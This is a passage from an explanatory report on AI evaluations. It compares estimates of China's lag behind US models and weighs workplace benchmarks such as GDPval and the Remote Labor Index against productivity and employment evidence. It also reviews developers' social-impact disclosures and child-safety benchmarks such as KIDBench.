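| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, hacking only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 with leading closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, before Kimi K3 | Best Chinese with best US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
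| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models since January | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| Barry, after GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 with leading closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The two CAISI gaps for GLM-5.2 are differences between release dates. The model came out in June 2026 and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

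Several other estimates are much smaller. The lowest, a couple of weeks, comes from the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The article cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had "caught up". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, quotes a Tsinghua University dean who puts the gap at two or three months. It also reports an estimate of about 3 percent from analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, without saying what the percentage measures.

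### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the disagreement. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek reported, but only matched one about eight months old on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers couldn't have trained on those questions. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on a private software test and by 17 on a partly private reasoning test, but by only one on GPQA Diamond. These gaps could mean that V4 Pro was tuned to well-known benchmarks or that it is weaker at long software tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

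Claims about hacking show the same problem. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. On Barry's index, the model is six to seven months behind. An index that draws on several tests is better evidence of general skill than a company's best result, even when the company reports that result truthfully.

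Kimi K3 also looks weaker the closer a test gets to a complete attack. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target software in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and K3's overall score for hacking has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

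Estimates also depend on which models they include. RANE notes that the July rankings with K3 near the top left out Anthropic's Mythos, which wasn't publicly available. That's reasonable for a business choosing a product, but a defence ministry would want to include unreleased models, which would probably make the American lead look longer. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

The size of the American lead also depends on how it is measured. Stanford's AI Index, which China Daily also cites, put it at 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. The lead is unlikely to have changed that much within months, so these figures almost certainly measure different things. Percentages can also make a gap look trivial. If one model scores 96 percent and another 93, the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

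A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but converting one into the other is hard. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the eight-point gap between open and closed models equals about seven months of progress, yet Epoch AI measured a lag of four months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. An open model may match a closed one from four months earlier just as a new closed model moves well ahead.

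In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Their main example is a September report from an American developer that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so the example suggests a gap not much shorter than six months. The committees' stronger argument is that anyone can download the Chinese model and cheaply remove its safeguards, which makes a lead of that length less reassuring.

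A country can also be ahead in how widely its models are used, even if they trail by several months on capability. China Daily reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in the 30 days to early October. The House committees found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

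There is too little published evidence to say which country's models are safer. Nine leading Chinese developers had published a safety result for only 31 of 857 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters story on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The companies may have run tests privately. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had mixed results. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it when it was working as an agent.

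### Countries with few published scores

For most countries, even a rough estimate in months is impossible, because their developers publish so few results. For *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for scores from the 12 organisations that the Indian government funds to build models. Only one, Sarvam AI, had published results across several fields. According to the text, ten had published none in the fields studied, but the paper's table lists "limited" results for one of those ten, a video company.

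Sarvam's largest model scores 90.6 percent on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and 98.6 percent on MATH-500. These are strong results, but the leading developers in the comparison no longer report either test because top models score so close to the maximum. Sarvam's model trails clearly on harder tests. It scores 78.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 94.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 11.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 64.7 percent for the best model.

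Agarwal and Jain also compare it with Inkling, a model they class as closer in scale, which scores 46.0 percent on the same exam. But the comparison is uneven, because Inkling uses about four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each piece of text it processes. Agarwal and Jain took all the scores from other people's reports and ran no tests themselves.

Agarwal and Jain note that the lack of scores for some organisations doesn't show that their models are weak. They propose rating the evidence in each field separately from the models, according to how standardised the tests are, how many developers take part, whether outsiders have checked the results and how well the country's models are covered. They also suggest that governments evaluating publicly funded AI programmes consider whether developers publish their scores, which would show India what its funding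 had produced.

Such a programme would also need tests in Indian languages. The database behind *Evaluation Cards* contains a disproportionate number of English-language benchmarks, and a model built for Tamil or Marathi speakers could serve them well without rising in most international rankings.

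## Can it do real work, and will it replace workers?

AI models can now produce many office documents that experts rate at least as highly as a professional's, but they still fail most freelance design and video projects. In software, AI has increased the amount of code people write far more than the number of programs they release. AI's effect on employment is much less clear, because no test of a model can measure it and changes in hiring can have other causes.

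People often run four claims together, although each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model can do a task | Experts compare its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which |
| It helps a worker | People do the same work with and without AI, and someone measures quality and total time, including checking |
| It raises a firm's output | Counts of finished products or sales, compared with similar teams or firms that don't use AI |
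| It reduces employment | Payroll or hiring records, compared with a good estimate of what would have happened without AI |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. A model may draft a contract in a minute without helping a lawyer who then spends all afternoon checking it. A lawyer who does save time may not finish more cases if the courts are slow. And a law firm that handles more cases might hire more lawyers.

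### Office tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of office work, from things that professionals had produced in their jobs. To choose occupations, the researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations that earn the most in total wages and are mostly digital. A language model classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60 percent were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year.

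Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product a professional made in response. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one in which a sound technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The bass player also plays the accordion, which needs its own connection box, and the drummer sings and wants a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position.

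To grade the work, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled products from people and models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the graders covered only 220 of the tasks. Two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, so there is a fair amount of taste in the scores. The graders could sometimes guess which model had done the work, too. (Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

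In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged 47.6 percent of its products to be as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that by April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI designed the test and makes the top-scoring model, which is a reason for some caution, although it published the first results with a competitor in the lead.

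These percentages include ties, so 84.9 percent doesn't mean that the model beat the professional that often. Including ties is reasonable, since an employer would usually be happy with work that matches a professional's.

GDPval leaves out a lot of what people do at work. It has no physical tasks, and none that require much unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. Each request also contains all the information the model needs, whereas in an office, finding out what the boss wants can be a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the requests, the model's performance fell.

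More recent scores for GDPval tasks can be misleading in another way. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which scores models on a scale that sets another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points. The scores therefore show how models compare with one another, not with a professional. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied.

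Scores on other tests of professional work are still rising. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That drop in cost may matter more to an employer than the higher score.

### Freelance projects that clients paid for

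The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. It is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI.

The projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people for individual jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reviewers started with 550 projects and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and 3D modelling. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone.

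Trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as what the freelancer delivered. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They agreed 94.4 percent of the time, though it's easier to agree when nearly all the agents' work fails.

At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of the 240 projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on 218 projects.) Developers have released stronger models since then, so the best rate is probably higher now.

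The jump from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects both better models and more support for the agents. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July, the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs to work with. A second AI agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Giving agents this support is a sensible way to find out what the models can do.

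If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every attempt, each accepted project would cost about $950, because most attempts fail. The human work cost $633 on average. Actual spending was lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects would finish without reaching it, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one good result in six.

Flaws in a finished project can be hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an automated score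 on this kind of work could be fine for comparing models but badly wrong about how much work they can do.

The index excludes physical work, jobs that require direct contact with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs whose results take months to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. So 15.8 percent is not the share of freelance work that AI can do, let alone the share of all jobs.

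### Why did GPT-5.5 score 85 percent on one test and 6 percent on the other?

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 percent of GDPval tasks but on only 6.3 percent of Remote Labor Index projects. Depending on which figure they quote, people could argue that AI is about to replace professionals or that it is all hype.

The work itself is probably the main reason for the difference. The graders' standard explains little of it, since in both cases they asked roughly whether the AI's product was at least as good as a professional's. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can largely produce by writing text and code. Many freelance projects require an agent to use design or video software and check by eye that the result looks right, and the Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use one of the weakest skills of today's agents. Among the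 failures of the first agents tested, 45.6 percent involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7 percent involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early.

On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI, which is a problem for applying time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) to this kind of work.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession. An architect, for example, also has to talk clients out of bad ideas, find out why the planning office is unhappy, and take responsibility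 if the roof leaks.

### How much time does a worker save?

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take the same amount of time. AI halves the time needed for six of them and doesn't help with the other four. The worker saves half of 60 percent, or 30 percent of the original working time. But somebody has to check what the AI produced, and if that takes 10 percent of the original working time, the saving falls to 20 percent.

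The headline "AI speeds up 60 percent of the tasks in this job" would be true even though the worker would still be needed for 80 percent of the hours.

Sometimes the AI produces the whole result and the worker redoes it if it isn't good enough. In that case:

Average time = time to check + (chance of failure × time to do it yourself)

The average GDPval task takes an expert seven hours. If checking takes one hour and GPT-5.5 fails 15.1 percent of the time, the expert spends about 2.1 hours per task on average, a saving of roughly 70 percent. A typical Remote Labor Index project takes a freelancer 11.5 hours. The same model fails on about 94 percent of these projects, so the average with the model is 11.8 hours, slightly longer than working without it. With Fable 5's success rate, the average would be 10.7 hours, a small saving.

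This calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which is often too harsh because a bad draft may contain useful parts. It also assumes that the person checking notices every failure, which is too generous, as the fake bathroom picture shows.

Some published speed figures are much larger than the gains workers are likely to see because they leave out the time people spend checking the output. Dataconomy quotes OpenAI's finding that models can complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. OpenAI immediately added that this counts only the model's running time and price, and leaves out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the result into a real workplace. With one hour of checking, the 100-fold speedup in the example above falls to a little over threefold.

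The time needed for checking depends on how predictable the failures are. An accountant could check only the tax tables if a model always got those wrong and everything else right, but has to check everything if it makes the same number of mistakes in random places. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that unreliable performance, rather than poor performance, holds AI back in business. One of their examples is Devin, a coding agent that did well on a standard software benchmark but performed inconsistently when people tried it. The example is old, and both writers run organisations whose business is evaluation, but their argument holds for newer models too. GDPval's win rate doesn't measure reliability, because a spreadsheet that loses for ugly formatting counts the same as one that loses for invented data.

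This arithmetic can't replace an uplift study of people doing their actual jobs. People may also use saved time in unexpected ways. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a field study of a workplace where AI did not free up time. Workers took on a wider range of tasks and handled several AI-assisted ones at once, and their work became more intense and fragmented. Some of the extra work may have been valuable to the employer, but most people wouldn't expect this result from a tool said to save time.

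### Why does so much more code produce only a little more software?

Software is a good place to look for AI's effects on output, because developers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share later reversed didn't rise, which counts against the suspicion that the extra code was junk.

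But the order makes the result harder to interpret. Developers who know that management wants twice as much can work longer hours or split one change into two pull requests. Pull requests are also an intermediate step, not the product customers buy. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of the order, researchers would need a similar group of developers who got the same tools but not the order.

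Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

Simple arithmetic can account for a drop of this size. Suppose that writing code makes up 36 percent of the work behind a release, and that deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on make up the other 64 percent. If AI makes only the coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180 percent), the total time falls to:

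0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

The same team can then produce about 30 percent more releases (1 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3). Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only about 56 percent. Coding's 36 percent share of the time is an assumption chosen to fit the result, so the calculation doesn't prove that slow review and testing are to blame. Developers may also be using AI for small experiments they never meant to release. But the calculation shows that the two figures don't contradict each other, and that even better coding models would soon stop helping unless the other steps became faster too.

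The slower steps can even get worse. If developers write twice as many changes and the same number of people review them, each reviewer has twice as much to read. The firm can let the queue grow, review less carefully, or move some developers from writing to reviewing. It could also use AI to review the code, but that helps only to the extent that the firm trusts the AI reviewer.

Demand limits the gains at the last step. People have limited time to try new apps, so 30 percent more releases needn't lead to 30 percent more downloads. The additional programs may also be less useful than the earlier ones, because developers presumably built the most promising ideas first. A firm's revenue could therefore grow much less than its software output.

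### Will there be fewer jobs?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Whether it does depends partly on how much more of the work people will buy when it gets cheaper, which no evaluation of a model measures.

In the ten-task example, each job takes 80 percent of the original hours, so a firm with 100 workers could do the same amount of work with 80. But if customers wanted 25 percent more work, the firm would still need all 100. The table is for a hypothetical firm whose only cost is wages and which passes the whole saving on to customers, so its prices fall by 20 percent.

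| How customers respond to the 20 percent price cut | Increase in work | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| They buy the same amount | 0% | 80 |
| They buy a little more | 12% | 90 |
| They spend the same amount of money | 25% | 100 |
| They buy a lot more | 40% | 112 |

The AI is equally good in every row. Demand for payroll processing is probably close to the top of the table, since a company needs to pay its staff only once a month however cheap the processing becomes. Demand for software might be nearer the bottom, at least for a while. If the firm kept part of the saving as profit, prices would fall less and it would need fewer workers than the table shows, unless it used the money to expand.

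Hiring data can show what has happened so far. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA studied 49,610 freelancers who completed about 2.26 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models.

Clients also chose freelancers differently after ChatGPT appeared. In the exposed categories, profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would be hired. The hourly rate became a better predictor, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. So some of AI's effect may be lower pay for experienced people, which a count of jobs wouldn't measure.

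The study doesn't fully isolate AI's effect. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once in November 2022, so there is no comparable market without it. Researchers can compare kinds of work that are more and less exposed to AI, but anything else that hurt the more exposed kinds around the same time would look like an effect of AI. For instance, the data begin during the pandemic, when demand for remote work was unusual. Freelance contracts also differ from employment. A client who stops hiring a freelance translator may have switched to a chatbot or given the work to an employee who uses one.

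OpenAI and Upwork published a more optimistic study, *Work at the Frontier*, in November 2026. It also reports that demand for freelance services is shifting, but it emphasises that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours of work. Both companies have a commercial interest in that message. The two studies could easily both be right, because AI-related projects can grow while ordinary writing jobs decline. Larger budgets also don't show that AI made the projects larger, since clients with big, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

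Payroll records cover ordinary employees, which makes them better evidence about employment in general. Researchers usually compare jobs that AI could affect with jobs it probably can't, before and after AI spread. This removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as a recession. But it can exaggerate the number of jobs lost. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and six people in the first group lose their jobs because of AI and find work in the second. The first group then has 94 workers and the second has 106. The comparison shows a gap of 12 workers, although total employment hasn't changed.

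A study that finds a relative decline in jobs exposed to AI needs to show where the workers went. It would also be more convincing if it compared similar firms that adopted AI at different times, though early adopters may already have been growing faster or planning cuts.

The effect may also be hard to see because it builds slowly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government list of what people do in their jobs. They found that AI's abilities mostly improved gradually and across a wide range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If firms respond just as gradually, employment data may not show a sharp break that researchers can attribute to AI, so the lack of one would be weak evidence that AI is having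 no effect. The study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so it doesn't show whether robots or design tools will improve in the same way.

### The decision-maker's dilemma

Most people who have to decide about AI at work must do so before economists settle its effect on employment. A hospital administrator or a newspaper editor may need to choose this year whether to buy a particular tool. Schwartz and Waters use the term "decision-maker's dilemma" for the problem of having to decide whether and how to use AI without solid evidence of how it behaves in the places one is responsible for. Benchmark scores are available, but they come from other tasks, under better conditions, often with no users at all.

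Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence:

- Abstract knowledge is about what a model can do in principle. A benchmark may show, for example, that it can solve a set of algebra problems.
- Contextual knowledge is about what happened in one setting. A pilot project may show which workarounds the staff used.
- Systematic knowledge is about patterns across many organisations and over time, such as whether a tool saves work or creates it, and who ends up with the extra burden.

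GDPval and the Remote Labor Index belong to the abstract layer, even though their tasks come from real jobs, because nobody uses the results. The study of 802 developers is contextual, since it covers a single firm. Buyers would most like to have systematic knowledge, which is also the most expensive to collect. Schwartz and Waters compare it to epidemiology. A clinical trial can show that a drug works, but a city planner can't use it to predict how a virus will spread through a particular school system.

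They propose to collect it through FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University. FRAME would recruit standing panels, with thousands of people taking part remotely, and give them realistic tasks and access to commercial AI systems. Participants could use the AI however they liked, or ignore it. They would report where they got confused, what they corrected and when they gave up, while the software recorded details such as how many steps they took and whether they went back to their old way of working.

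FRAME would also run the same tasks with scripted prompts and no people. The difference between the two sets of results should show how much depends on the users. Schwartz and Waters call the variety in how people use AI "user entropy", and argue that ordinary benchmarks treat it as noise to remove. In their example, a transport company wants to know which parts of routing and customer notification it can leave entirely to AI and which a dispatcher still needs to check. If the scripted runs go well but people keep overriding the system on unusual deliveries, the company has learned something that a benchmark or sales demonstration would not have shown.

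The idea is sensible, and sharing one set of panels would be much cheaper than having every organisation build its own. But the 2026 paper is still a plan. It reports no trial results and doesn't yet give the exact formulas for its measures. The comparison between people and scripts also doesn't show whether the AI saved anyone time, because that would require some participants to do the same tasks without AI.

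The panels also differ from a real workplace. FRAME would recreate companies' working conditions with stand-in tasks instead of using their internal data. This protects privacy but leaves out the colleagues, deadlines and angry customers that affect how people use a tool at work. A nurse on a panel might check every answer carefully because checking is the point of the exercise, but stop doing so on a busy night shift. Repeated rounds could reveal slow changes, such as growing reliance on AI, but no panel of this kind can measure how many jobs a company adds or cuts.

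Organisations would pay for trials of the systems they are interested in. Schwartz and Waters say that sponsors can choose the questions, but not the methods or whether the results are published. This protects individual studies fairly well, but the overall evidence could still concentrate on the questions that paying sponsors care about. Studies of whether a system lets an organisation employ fewer people may get more funding than studies of what happens to the people it no longer employs.

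### Foreign-policy work, where few suitable tests exist

Some kinds of work have hardly any tests, even abstract ones. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world questions, such as how language models compare with human experts in war games or whether they are biased about disputed territories. The other seven used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy.

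The count may be too low, because the screening relied on titles and abstracts and could have missed relevant tests inside papers on other subjects. Governments may also have classified evaluations that no search would find. Still, a foreign minister would find very little published evidence about AI, far less than the many benchmarks available to a software manager.

Foreign policy is hard to benchmark. The board game Diplomacy has fixed rules and a winner, but real governments can negotiate over the rules, and people can disagree about whether a government succeeded, because it may want security, trade and re-election from a single agreement. Governments also hide their intentions, so a tester often can't know whether a model read another country correctly. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had made a different offer. The best test material would be records of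 real negotiations, which states are especially unwilling to release.

The paper proposes breaking the work into smaller tasks that people can check. A model could map the parties to a dispute and their interests, look for signs that a conflict is about to escalate, review the wording of a draft agreement, or track whether the parties are keeping to it. Testers can check whether the model's citations are accurate and whether it preserves warnings about uncertain information. For each task, they would record which questions the test can't settle, and a human official would remain responsible for the decision.

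The paper also suggests comparing people working alone, the model working alone and the two together, where possible. This would provide evidence closer to the second claim in this section than to the first. Suppose officials with AI find more problems in a draft treaty than officials without it, but miss some that they would once have caught themselves. A score for the model alone would not show either fact, and a ministry would want to know both before it changed how many people read its treaties.

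Some critics think that foreign policy shouldn't have benchmarks at all, because they turn contested political judgement into a number. The paper accepts this objection to any general ranking of models as diplomats, but not to benchmarks for the smaller tasks. That distinction seems reasonable. An official can check whether a model has quoted a ceasefire agreement correctly by looking at the text, but two experienced diplomats may never agree on whether the ceasefire was worth the concessions.

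## What does it do to children, fairness, privacy and the environment?

Evaluations provide much less evidence about these effects than about what models can do. Outside researchers often test models for bias and harmful content, but developers publish little about privacy, energy use or the people who label their data. Child safety tests measure how a chatbot replies to a child's question, so they can't show how months of talking to a chatbot affect the child.

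### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later, most of them by outsiders. (This is a separate study from *Evaluation Cards*, though some of the same researchers worked on both.) They scored each source on how much detail it gave about seven kinds of social impact:

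- 0 means that the source didn't mention the subject, or did so only in general terms.
- 1 means a vague statement, such as "We check for X".
- 2 means a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

A report could also score a 1 on energy and financial costs by giving technical details, such as the type of chip, from which someone could estimate those costs.

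| Kind of impact | Release reports that scored 0 | Companies' average score at release | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
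| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

Across all seven kinds, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The way the team counted exaggerates this gap. They searched for outside work by subject, so an outside paper that didn't cover privacy wasn't counted as a privacy source, while a developer's report that didn't cover it scored 0. The scores also measure only how much detail a source gives, so a badly designed bias test could still get a 3 if it was thoroughly documented.

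Developers' reports on energy have become much less detailed. The average score fell from 2.25 for the four models in the study from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 from the third quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the next, about where it had been two years earlier. With so few models in each quarter, a few thorough reports can change the average a lot. Following individual companies gives better evidence of a decline. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

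### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people with experience of evaluations, five of them at companies. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The disclosure laws described earlier focus on catastrophic risks, so they put little pressure on developers to report the impacts in the table.

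Companies sometimes stay silent to protect their reputations. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said that their company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Fear of embarrassment can also lead to more testing. Companies worry that their chatbots will produce hate speech, which helps explain why sensitive content has the highest score in the table.

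Others said the work was hard because most kinds of social impact lack good tests and there are too few researchers to run them. This is a plausible excuse for privacy and labour, where methods are poor, but a weak one for energy, which developers used to report. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts and all worked in North America or Europe, so developers elsewhere may have other reasons.

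### Which facts can outsiders check?

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it for bias without the developer's help. They might submit the same job application hundreds of times under two names and compare the model's ratings. They can also ask the same medical questions in English and Swahili to see whether speakers of one language get worse answers.

Prompting a model won't reveal how many people labelled its training data, which countries they live in or what they earned, so the table shows no outside results for labour. Only the developer can say where the training data came from or how much computing power training took.

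Outside researchers can measure how much electricity an open-weight model uses by downloading it and running it on their own computers. The study found 18 outside results on the environmental costs of models from Alibaba, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. For Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, it found 101 outside results on sensitive content and none on environmental costs.

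Privacy is also partly testable. An outsider can try to make a model reproduce personal details from its training data. Failing to extract any is only weak reassurance, because the tester doesn't know what was in the data or whether a better prompt would have worked.

Even a good bias test of a model leaves most of the fairness question unanswered. Reuel and colleagues separate a model's own properties from its effects on people and society, and study only the properties. Suppose a model rates job applications from women two points lower out of 100 than those from men. That bias could keep many women from getting an interview if an employer uses the ratings to choose whom to interview, but it may have no effect on hiring if the employer only uses the model to correct spelling in the job advert. Finding out whether anyone missed out on a job because of the model requires studying the employer's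 decisions.

### How many young people turn to AI for company?

A third of young people have used AI as a companion, according to a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 82 percent had used it to look things up. In most countries, those with AI companions were more likely to rate the quality of the relationship as medium than as high or low, although almost half of Australians with AI companions rated it as high.

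That survey included no one under 15. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) studied 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17 through an app that parents use to monitor their children's devices, so the data don't depend on what children remember or admit. Half of those aged 15 to 17 used generative AI apps, as did 20 percent of those aged 10 to 12 and 9 percent of those aged 8 and 9. A small group used them heavily. Families who buy a monitoring app may be stricter than average, and records of which apps children open don't show whether they wanted help with homework or someone to talk to.

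Researchers have to ask young people to find out how they use AI for emotional support. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 18 percent of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. In another survey, about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed them with generative AI, and those who had trouble getting care were the most likely to do so. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, based on nearly 2,850 teenagers, draws particular attention to boys and daily users who turn to AI for social and emotional reasons.

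So a child-safety test needs to cover much more than homework and swear words.

### What child-safety tests measure

Most safety tests are designed with adult users in mind. Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) criticized this in *Safe-Child-LLM* and built a benchmark for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. Several other benchmarks for children have followed.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, one of the most detailed tests of how AI models respond to children, in this case those aged 7 to 11. The researchers wrote 500 questions, such as whether it's okay to lie to make someone happy, based on online accounts from parents, teachers and childcare workers of what children ask. They asked each question in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with a hint such as a mention of a school friend, and with an instruction telling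 the model that the user was aged 7 to 11. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safe content, suitable language and emotional support.

The 13 models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 without any sign of a child. Hints of a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98.

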